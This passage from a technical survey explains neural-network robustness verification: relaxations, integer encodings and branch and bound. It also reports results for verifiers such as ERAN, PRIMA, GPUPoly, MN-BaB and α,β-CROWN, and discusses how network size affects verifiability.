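2. For each group, it bounds the combinations of inputs in which every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. A group of k neurons gets 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. For x₃ and x₄ there are eight: a lower and an upper bound on each of x₃, x₄, x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄.
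3. It cuts the resulting shape wherever one of the inputs is zero. Within each piece, every ReLU either returns zero or returns its input unchanged.
4. It joins the pieces into one convex shape, adding the outputs one at a time to keep the number of dimensions low.
5. It adds the constraints from all groups to the linear program for the network.

In the example, cutting the diamond produces four triangles with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The two ReLUs send these corners to (0, 0), (2, 0) or (0, 2). The sum x₅ + x₆ is at most 2 at each of these three points and therefore throughout their convex hull. On larger networks, the approximation lets PRIMA process up to a hundred times as many groups as the exact computation. PRIMA also handles other activation functions, while k-ReLU works only for ReLU.

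A verifier can also get past the limit without grouping neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) bounds a neuron's output using the separate inputs to its weighted sum, instead of the sum alone. Because x₁ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂, which is never negative. So x₅ ≤ 1 + x₂, and similarly x₆ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives x₇ ≤ 2. The limit that Salman and colleagues proved does not apply because these constraints use x₂ as well as each neuron's input sum.

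### Exact encodings with integer variables

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, removes the relaxation error completely. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable neuron with input x, output y and input range [l, u], the verifier adds one variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

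If a = 1, the constraints force y = x, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. In the example, the solver has to consider four combinations of values for two such variables, and none allows x₇ to exceed 2.

If a can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, the constraints of the exact encoding allow exactly the points in the triangle relaxation. MILP solvers solve this easier linear program first, then search over values of a where its answer is not good enough.

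The number of combinations doubles with every unstable neuron, so ERAN also offers ways to use the exact encoding selectively. RefineZono starts from DeepZ's bounds and RefinePoly from DeepPoly's, and both tighten them with linear and mixed-integer programs. For example, the solver can search for the largest and smallest input that an individual neuron can receive. A narrower range makes the neuron's triangle smaller or shows that the neuron is stable, which tightens the bounds in later layers. If the solver runs out of time, the best bound it has proved so far is still valid. According to ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, the default time limits are one second. RefinePoly also adds PRIMA's constraints. Users can restrict the exact encoding to the last layers or choose a complete mode based on MILP.

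### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound searches through cases directly. When a bound isn't good enough, the verifier can choose an unstable neuron and treat negative and positive inputs to it as two separate cases. In each case that neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. For the property that x₇ stays below 2.5, the calculation is:

| Case | Upper bound on x₇ | Largest value | Next step |
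|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split on x₃ |
| x₃ ≤ 0 | 0 + ½x₄ + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| x₃ ≥ 0 | x₃ + ½x₄ + 1 | 3 | Split on x₄ |
| x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≥ 0 | x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ | 2 | Proved |
| x₃ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≤ 0 | x₃ + 0 = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Proved |

The three final cases cover every input, so the property holds. The first needs no further split, even though x₄ can still take either sign, because its bound is already below 2.5. A network with p unstable neurons has up to 2ᵖ cases, so branch and bound is practical only when it can settle most of them in large groups, without splitting each group further.

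A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a neuron. In the example, treating x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 separately lowers the bound only from 3 to about 2.67, so the verifier would need more splits. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs better. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for smaller networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to the tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

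Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early solver based on case splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then checks whether each output is the ReLU of its input. If an output is wrong, Reluplex corrects it and repairs any linear constraint that the correction broke. It splits on a neuron only when repeated corrections fail.

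Suppose Reluplex searches the example for an input with x₇ ≥ 2.5. It might start with x₃ = x₄ = 1, x₅ = 1.5 and x₆ = 1. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but x₅ should be 1. Correcting it lowers x₇ to 2, and raising x₆ to 1.5 to compensate makes x₆ wrong. After a few such rounds, Reluplex would split on the sign of x₃ or x₄. Postponing splits can avoid many of them, but Reluplex was still slow. Salman and colleagues write that it can take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input to a network with 300 neurons.

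Marabou, a later verifier that also uses case splitting, can reuse results from one search in the next. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of neuron signs that contain no counterexample. A combination that contains none at one radius also contains none at a smaller radius around the same input, so the verifier can skip it there. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on sequences of related problems.

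### Tighter bounds within each case

Since branch and bound may have to bound thousands of cases, each bound should be tight and quick to compute. α,β-CROWN mainly uses backsubstitution on graphics processors, which is much faster than solving a linear program for every case. The α and β in its name stand for two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the unstable neurons' lower lines, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. DeepPoly sets them by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. In the example, backsubstitution bounds x₇ from below by

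$$\alpha_5x_3+\alpha_6x_4=(\alpha_5+\alpha_6)x_1+(\alpha_5-\alpha_6)x_2 ,$$

whose minimum over the box is −2 times the larger slope. With both slopes at 1, the bound is −2. Lowering both slopes to 0 raises the bound to 0, the true minimum.

LeCates and Wu (2026) describe the search in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. The verifier starts with the slopes that CROWN would choose and runs backsubstitution. It then calculates how the final bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. It repeats these steps for as long as the improvement is worth the time. Every setting it tries gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point.

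The lower slopes can affect upper bounds too. The upper bound on x₈ = x₅ − x₆ uses the lower line for x₆, because x₆ has a negative coefficient. This bound is 3 when α₆ = 1 and 2 when α₆ is ½ or less. The best slopes for the two bounds can differ, so the verifier optimises the slopes separately for each bound.

The β values handle the conditions that come from splitting. When x₃ and x₄ are both non-negative, x₇ = 2x₁. Minimising 2x₁ over the whole input box gives −2, at x₁ = −1, but x₃ and x₄ cannot both be non-negative there. Backsubstitution alone misses this because its last step uses only the box. β-CROWN subtracts the split conditions with multipliers that are not allowed to be negative:

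$$x_7\ \ge\ x_7-\beta_3x_3-\beta_4x_4\qquad\text{for all }\beta_3,\beta_4\ge 0 .$$

This holds throughout the case because x₃ and x₄ are non-negative there. When both multipliers are 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁ − 2x₁ = 0, so the lower bound rises from −2 to 0. The verifier can optimise the multipliers the same way as the slopes, without calling a linear programming solver.

Cutting planes are additional linear constraints, such as x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2, that remove points from a relaxation without removing any real counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN includes two methods that use cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives them from cases that the search has already settled. For instance, let a₅ and a₆ be the 0-or-1 variables of the two neurons. If the verifier has ruled out counterexamples when both inputs are positive, any remaining counterexample must satisfy a₅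 + a₆ ≤ 1. The exact encoding also contains x₅ ≤ 2a₅ and x₆ ≤ 2a₆, so x₇ ≤ 2(a₅ + a₆) ≤ 2, which rules out counterexamples in all the other cases.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, removes parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample and then recomputes the bounds on what is left. Here the original upper bound is x₁ + 2, so an input with x₇ ≥ 2.5 would need x₁ ≥ 0.5. Once the verifier discards the rest of the box, x₃ and x₄ range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The new upper lines give

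$$x_7\le\left(0.8x_3+0.4\right)+\left(0.8x_4+0.4\right)=1.6x_1+0.8\le 2.4 ,$$

which proves the property without splitting on any neuron. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team stated that the method cut problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a controlled system settles into a stable state. This is the developers' own figure for one type of problem.

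### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

None of these improvements guarantees that a complete verifier will finish quickly. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed when they introduced Reluplex. One can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. Take

$$(p\ \text{or}\ q)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not }p\ \text{or not }q),$$

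which is true when exactly one of p and q is true. Let p and q be network inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression ReLU(1 − p − q) is 1 when both are false, which violates the first clause, and 0 for the other three assignments. ReLU(p + q − 1) does the same for the second clause.

Inputs such as p = 0.5 have no logical meaning, so the network also has to penalise them. The expression p − ReLU(2p − 1) gives the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output is

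$$\begin{aligned}
s=2&-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p-q)-\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)\\
&-\left[p-\mathrm{ReLU}(2p-1)\right]-\left[q-\mathrm{ReLU}(2q-1)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The four subtracted terms are never negative, so the output s reaches 2 only when all four are zero, meaning p and q are each 0 or 1 and both clauses hold, as with p = 1 and q = 0. The property "s stays below 2" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true.

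The same construction works for longer formulas, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. A verifier that could quickly settle every property of every network could also quickly decide whether any such formula can be made true. No known algorithm can do this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This result means that no method can be sound, complete and fast on all networks, unless that widespread belief is wrong. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem, so using a perfect relaxation doesn't avoid this limit.

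How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, but also on how many neurons are unstable in the region and how close the initial bounds already are to what the property requires. The three networks in the table from Salman and colleagues each have 200 hidden neurons. For the network with certified training, the MILP solver settled every test image at a radius of 0.1. For the normally trained network, at the smaller radius of 0.03, it left more than a quarter of the images undecided after an hour each. NP-completeness does not establish which networks are hard to verify, or that all networks above a certain size are, so *Bounding the Black Box* is wrong to infer a size limit from it.

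### How much joint constraints can achieve

Researchers have recently studied whether better relaxations could make splitting unnecessary. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, which are made of linear pieces joined together. Different networks can compute the same function, so a relaxation that is inexact on one may be exact on another. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a network that DeepPoly bounds exactly. With multi-neuron relaxations, this holds for every piecewise linear function of one input, convex or not.

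With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate this with

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad x_1,x_2\in[0,1].$$

The true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. Rewriting the network doesn't help, because no ReLU network that computes this function has exact bounds under a single-neuron relaxation. k-ReLU also gives 1.5, because there is no second unstable neuron to group with the first. A relaxation that also relates the neuron's output to x₂ includes the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact maximum.

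Mao and colleagues then prove that multi-neuron relaxations can also leave an error. This holds even for the strongest relaxation that works one layer at a time, which computes the exact convex hull for all neurons in the layer together. In one of their examples, the first layers can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every point the first layers can produce, but 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the reachable points also contains (1, 1), so the computed lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

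Constraints that span several layers have the same problem. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which the best relaxation across that fraction still fails. They insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, so the two important parts of the network are too far apart for one constraint to cover both. A complete verifier therefore needs something besides a convex relaxation, such as splitting.

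Joint constraints can still reduce the number of splits. Mao and colleagues compare two versions of branch and bound, one using single-neuron relaxations and the other using the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. In the worst case, the second version never needs more cases than the first, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. For x₇ in the example, the stronger relaxation gives the exact range without splitting, while splitting until every neuron is stable produces four cases.

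This comparison probably overstates the practical advantage. It requires exact bounds, so the single-neuron method must continue until no unstable neurons remain. A verifier that only needs to prove x₇ < 2.5 can stop after three cases, as in the table above, and on larger networks stopping early can save much more work. The strongest relaxation also takes a great deal of computation for a wide layer.

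Mao and colleagues suggest using multi-neuron relaxations that take less computation inside branch and bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) had already combined the two, and the cutting planes in α,β-CROWN can also involve several neurons, so Mao and colleagues are not quite right that all existing methods use single-neuron relaxations. They leave practical algorithms to future work, and their theorems do not settle whether needing fewer cases makes up for the extra time spent on each.

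## The ERAN verifier: components, results and limits

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) at ETH Zurich developed DeepZ, DeepPoly, k-ReLU and PRIMA and combined them in one program, ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks). ERAN includes everything AI2 did, so the lab asks researchers who want to compare their work with AI2 to use ERAN instead. The lab released the code under the Apache open-source licence. Its papers on the methods, published between 2018 and 2022, show which networks the methods could handle and where they failed.

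### Components

ERAN is a Python program that reads a network and a property and passes most of the calculation to other software. The rules for the abstract domains are in ELINA, a separate library written in C. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that DeepZ and DeepPoly use ELINA for their linear algebra, on a CPU and with 64-bit numbers. Linear and mixed-integer programs go to Gurobi, a commercial solver whose licence is free for academic users. Another library, DeepG, handles rotations and other geometric transformations.

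The user chooses one of six analyses. DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, only compute bounds. RefineZono, RefinePoly and RefineGPUPoly also call Gurobi. The SRI Lab claims that all of ERAN except the Gurobi steps is sound under floating-point rounding. All six analyses can handle fully connected and convolutional networks, but support for other designs varies. For one network with skip connections, the lab's results list a figure for DeepZ and "N/A" for DeepPoly.

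### One query, from network file to answer

One of the lab's examples asks whether ConvBig, a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, is locally robust at a radius of 0.1. The command names the network file, the radius, the dataset and the domain, here DeepZ. ERAN then proceeds as follows:

1. It loads the network from its file and takes the first of 100 test images supplied with the program.
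2. It runs the network on the unchanged image. If the predicted class is wrong, it reports the error and goes on to the next image.
3. It builds the box of permitted images, in which each pixel can change by up to 0.1, and rescales the pixel values in the way the network expects.
4. It carries the box through the network layer by layer with DeepZ's rules and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, it prints "Verified safe".
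5. If the bound is not positive, it searches the box for a counterexample. If it finds one, it prints "Verified unsafe", together with the altered image and both the wrong and the correct label.
6. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it prints "Failed".

"Failed" is ERAN's word for "unknown". With RefineZono or RefinePoly, ERAN would call Gurobi before giving up on a proof.

In the published results, DeepZ proved this query for 97 per cent of the images, taking an average of 5 seconds per image. ERAN calculates this percentage using only the images that the network classified correctly, so it is higher than the certified accuracy whenever the network misclassifies any images.

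The order of the steps can vary. For the 2021 competition, the ERAN team first ran an attack, then attempted a proof using increasingly precise and computationally demanding abstractions, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

### The properties that ERAN accepts

Users can supply a zonotope instead of a box as the input region, which allows pixels to change together. For example, if the lighting on a 784-pixel digit shifts as a whole, each pixel has a centre value and a coefficient for one shared error term, so the input file lists 1,568 coefficients. This option works only with DeepZ and RefineZono, which also use zonotopes.

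Rotations are harder to describe because they move the contents of the image, so changing a single parameter, the angle, changes many pixels at once and in different ways. A box that contained every rotated image would also contain a vast number of images that no rotation produces. DeepG therefore bounds each pixel's value with linear expressions in the angle, which preserves some of the connection between pixels. It handles other geometric changes in the same way, with more parameters if necessary.

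ERAN can also verify robustness to deformations, in which each pixel moves its own small distance. The user sets a limit δ on how far a pixel can move and, optionally, a limit γ on how much the movements of neighbouring pixels can differ. Setting γ excludes distortions that aren't smooth, such as one pixel moving left while the next moves right, and leaves fewer cases to prove. Deformation proofs work with DeepPoly, with RefinePoly and in complete mode.

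ERAN comes with the ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties. It analysed the first four properties on all 45 networks in complete mode, with average times from 1.1 seconds for property 4 to 15.5 seconds for property 1. It analysed each of the other six on a single network, taking 2.1 seconds for property 10 and 111 seconds for property 8. These times are short because the networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters each.

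*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), an outside comparison, also tested ERAN's complete mode on small digit classifiers. Only ERAN and the study's own method, BaBSR, matched or beat a baseline built on a mixed-integer solver. The study then ran only these three methods on its full set of properties.

### DeepZ and DeepPoly on larger networks

The SRI Lab compared DeepZ with DeepPoly on networks that it had trained with DiffAI, its own form of certified training:

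| Dataset and network | Radius | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

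ConvBig has about 48,000 neurons in its version for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and about 62,000 in its CIFAR-10 version. ConvSuper has about 89,000.

DeepPoly took between three and ten times as long as DeepZ. It verified no more images than DeepZ on ConvSuper, or on ConvBig at a radius of 0.1. It did clearly better only at the largest radius for each dataset, where DeepZ verified fewer than half of the images. DeepZ is therefore a reasonable first choice for properties that are easy to prove.

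### Proved inputs against unbroken inputs

The exact number of remaining images that are robust is usually unknown, but it lies between two measurable bounds. It is at least the number that the verifier has proved robust, and at most the number that the network classifies correctly and that no attack has broken. A smaller gap between these bounds implies a more precise verifier.

The SRI Lab published both numbers for RefinePoly with PRIMA's constraints, its most precise incomplete analysis. All results are for the first 1,000 test images:

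| Network | Training | Radius | Classified correctly | Not broken | Proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | Normal | 0.026 | 960 | 842 | 510 | 159 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | Normal | 0.026 | 947 | 820 | 428 | 301 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | Normal | 0.015 | 972 | 901 | 690 | 224 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | Normal | 0.015 | 950 | 911 | 624 | 395 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | Normal | 0.12 | 980 | 746 | 598 | 42 s |
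| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 804 | 775 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Adversarial examples | 2/255 | 630 | 482 | 446 | 13 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | Adversarial examples | 2/255 | 631 | 613 | 483 | 176 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Certified training | 8/255 | 289 | 253 | 249 | 64 s |

ERAN left 332 images undecided for the normally trained 6×100 network but only 29 for ConvBig, although ConvBig has over 90 times as many neurons and its radius was more than ten times as large. ERAN also needed only about a tenth of the time per image for ConvBig. So neither network size nor radius is enough to predict whether ERAN can verify a network.

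PRIMA's constraints had already closed part of the gap for the 6×100 network. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified 51 per cent of the images, compared with 44 per cent for kPoly, which took about twice as long, and about 16 per cent for methods that only propagate bounds, such as DeepPoly.

For two of the networks, later results settle how many of the undecided images were robust. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, the paper on ERAN's successor MN-BaB, reports a new run of ERAN on two networks. Their accuracies and radii match those of ConvSmall and ConvBig in the table, so they are almost certainly the same networks. In the new run, the number of images proved robust equalled the number not ruled out, at 732 for ConvSmall and 786 for ConvBig.

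Of the 148 undecided images for ConvSmall, 134 were robust and only 14 had counterexamples, so nearly the whole gap came from loose bounds. For ConvBig, 11 of the 29 undecided images were robust and 18 were not, so counterexamples the attack missed accounted for more of the gap than the verifier did. The ConvSmall result makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that most of the 332 images for 6×100 are also robust.

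6×100 and ConvBig differ in architecture as well as training, so the contrast between them only suggests that training makes the difference. Two CIFAR-10 networks in the MN-BaB paper allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same architecture. The researchers trained both on adversarial examples, using stronger ones for ResNet6-B than for ResNet6-A. On 100 images at a radius of 1/255, ERAN proved 45 of a possible 75 for ResNet6-A and 66 of a possible 71 for ResNet6-B. The stronger training reduced the number of undecided images from 30 to 5, but it also reduced the number classified correctly from 84 to 79.

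Networks trained for robustness tend to have fewer unstable neurons, but they are usually less accurate. The CIFAR-10 ResNet in the table has the smallest gap, with only four images undecided, but it misclassifies 711 of the 1,000 unaltered images. Even a nearly complete verification result like this would be no use to someone who needs a good classifier.

### GPUPoly and networks of almost a million neurons

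Backsubstitution takes up most of DeepPoly's running time. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Christoph Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier that runs this step on graphics processors. GPUPoly uses DeepPoly's relaxation and has the same precision.

GPUPoly treats backsubstitution as matrix multiplication. Suppose a verifier is bounding all neurons of one layer and has worked back as far as layer k. Each row of a matrix M^k holds the coefficients of one neuron's bound, written in terms of the neurons in layer k. A second matrix F^k expresses the neurons in layer k in terms of those in layer k − 1. Leaving aside the constants and the ReLU steps, which are cheaper, one step back for the whole layer is

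$$M^{k-1}=M^kF^k .$$

Graphics processors are good at such products, but in a convolutional network most of the entries are zero. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small block of the previous layer, not from all of it. If the block at one layer is W neurons wide, the block one layer further back is

$$W'=(W-1)\,s+f$$

neurons wide, where f is the width of the filter and s is the number of positions it moves between neighbouring neurons. A neuron with a 3×3 filter depends on a block 3 neurons wide. If the layer before it has 2×2 filters and s = 1, the next block is 4 wide. GPUPoly stores and multiplies only these blocks.

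GPUPoly also avoids backsubstitution where it can. It first computes intervals for the whole network, which takes very little time. If the interval for a neuron's input has a fixed sign, the ReLU is linear and a tighter interval would not improve its relaxation. In the example network, the loose interval for x₇ shows that x₇ is never negative, so GPUPoly would skip backsubstitution for that neuron.

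On a normally trained network with 88,000 neurons, DeepPoly took a median of 271 seconds per image on a CPU, while GPUPoly took 0.27 seconds. On a DiffAI-trained network with 230,000 neurons, the median fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, making GPUPoly about 68,000 times faster.

The largest networks that Müller, Serre and colleagues tested were residual networks, deep networks with connections that skip layers. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

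| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Classified correctly | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Adversarial examples | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial examples | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 244 | 4.0 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

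Verifying an image on ResNet34, a network of almost a million neurons, takes 34.5 milliseconds. But the network classifies only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, and its certified accuracy is about 23 per cent.

GPUPoly's speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. It took more than 20,000 times as long on the ResNet18 trained on adversarial examples as on the other version, even though the radius was about one-sixteenth as large. At 397 seconds each, the 823 images that this network classified correctly would take nearly four days. In a poster on the same work, Serre, Müller and colleagues report no speed gain over DeepPoly for networks trained this way. Intervals settle too few of these networks' neurons for GPUPoly to skip much. On the DiffAI networks, an image for which the shortcut fails can take orders of magnitude longer than the median.

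GPUPoly does not need certified training at every radius. On the normally trained network with 88,000 neurons, it proved 8,885 of 9,901 images robust at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. For a network also called ConvSuper, the MN-BaB paper reports that ERAN proved only 0.5 per cent of images robust at a radius of 0.18, although up to 37.3 per cent could have been.

### Memory, solver time and unsupported layers

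Backsubstitution needs a lot of memory as well as time. If two fully connected layers have 60,000 neurons each, the bounds of one in terms of the other have 3.6 billion coefficients, or about 29 gigabytes as 64-bit numbers. The graphics processor in the GPUPoly experiments had 16 gigabytes of memory. GPUPoly can process the rows in smaller groups that fit, and running in 32-bit precision halves the size of each number. However, GPUPoly stores an interval for every coefficient to account for rounding, which doubles the memory again.

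RefinePoly has a different bottleneck, the Gurobi solver, which runs on a CPU. Müller and colleagues say this much slower solver is the main limit on PRIMA's speed. On fully connected networks, they could use the exact encoding to tighten neurons in the second ReLU layer, but encoding further layers took too long. On convolutional networks, they encoded some neurons in the last one or two fully connected layers.

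ERAN's results therefore depend on the solver's time limit and the computer it runs on. For a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A, the repository lists 50 proofs out of 100 images at 21 seconds each, while the PRIMA paper reports 57 at 88 seconds each. According to the repository, a faster processor can also change the results because Gurobi gets further before its time limit, which makes exact results difficult to reproduce. In the 2021 competition, the team found that ERAN needed both a powerful GPU and a powerful CPU, and that on the rented machines one slowed down the other.

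ERAN supports four kinds of non-linear step: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. These were enough to analyse DAVE, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image and has about 107,000 neurons. Because DAVE outputs an angle instead of a class, the verifier bounds the range of angles it can predict. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255, GPUPoly bounded the angle within a range of 19.6 degrees on average, and PRIMA narrowed this to 16.5. At 1/255, PRIMA took 130 seconds per image and GPUPoly took 1.6, with nearly the same certified error.

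Recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step and carry information forward, needed a separate tool. They multiply values that both depend on the input, as in sigmoid(x) · tanh(y), so a verifier has to enclose a curved surface between two planes instead of a curve between two lines. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) presented a verifier that does this, called PROVER, in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. It samples points on the surface, uses a linear program to find the plane that fits closest below them, and lowers that plane until it lies below the whole surface. It can then use DeepPoly's backsubstitution. PROVER verified speech classifiers, but its code is in a different repository from ERAN's.

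### MN-BaB and ERAN's present state

The SRI Lab's next verifier, MN-BaB, keeps PRIMA's constraints but no longer depends on Gurobi for most of its work. It uses multipliers to add the constraints to backsubstitution, as β-CROWN does with split conditions, and runs this step on a graphics processor. It then uses branch and bound, and the multipliers help it choose which neuron to split on. If a constraint has a large effect on the final bound, treating its neurons exactly is likely to help most.

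Mao and colleagues left open whether joint constraints justify the extra time they add to each case. On ResNet6-A, the constraints were worth the time. Under the same splitting rule, adding them raised the number of proved images from 42 to 47 and reduced the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. MN-BaB's own splitting rule, which also considers how much computation each split requires, raised the number to 55. ERAN had proved 45, so at least ten of the images it left undecided were robust.

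ERAN still outperformed its successor, MN-BaB, on some small networks. On the MNIST version of ConvSmall, it proved 73.2 per cent of the images robust, against 71.0 per cent for MN-BaB's best setting, because its mixed-integer solver could solve the whole problem. MN-BaB did better on larger networks. On ResNet8-A, where at most 70 per cent of the images could be robust, MN-BaB proved 23 per cent and ERAN 11 per cent.

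*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) records that an ETH Zurich team entered MN-BaB that year. Neither MN-BaB nor ERAN is among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. ERAN's code is still public, but in April 2024 the most recent publication listed in its documentation was the PRIMA paper from 2022, and its instructions still installed a version of Gurobi from 2021. This suggests that active development ended around 2022, although the code may have been repaired since then.

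Anyone who wanted to build on ERAN today would also have to maintain it. Vehicle is a language for writing network properties, and its developers keep a list of verifiers. The list, *Verifier Backends*, includes ERAN among those they might support, and notes that it has no automatic testing of code changes and requires proprietary software. Vehicle so far supports only Marabou.

Many of the techniques in ERAN are still in use. According to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected from the 2026 teams, α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with a mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks, much as RefinePoly does. This similarity may not come from ERAN, since α,β-CROWN descends from CROWN. Zonotopes are also common. Vibecheck, which came second, uses them along with several other methods, and CORA, which came sixth, passes batches of them through the network on a graphics processor.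 PyRAT, which came third, also uses their shared error terms to track how several inputs or networks are related, so it can verify properties that compare one network with another.

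## How large a network can be verified today

Premise 1 requires a verifier that can settle the property for a network as large as the one to be deployed. Whether a verifier can do this depends on more than the number of neurons. ERAN left far more images undecided on a normally trained network with about 500 neurons than on a network with 48,000 neurons and certified training. A researcher who calls a method "scalable" may mean that it can handle more parameters, more unstable neurons, more inputs, a larger perturbation radius or more types of layer, or that it needs less time per query. A method that improves on one of these often doesn't improve on the others.

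### Why the parameter count misleads

The annual verification competition includes examples in which these quantities do not increase together. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and "inputs" means the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
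|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | at least 117 | 0 | at most 83 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Database and streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
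| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The largest lattice network has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, although many of its weights are zero. It has only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces in which few neurons are unstable. For a network with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of each input once would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

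The instances on VGG16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. VGG16's first layer applies 3×3 filters, so changing one pixel affects at most nine positions in that layer, and the neurons at all other positions keep fixed values. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the verifier starts with far fewer unstable neurons than it would if the whole image could change.

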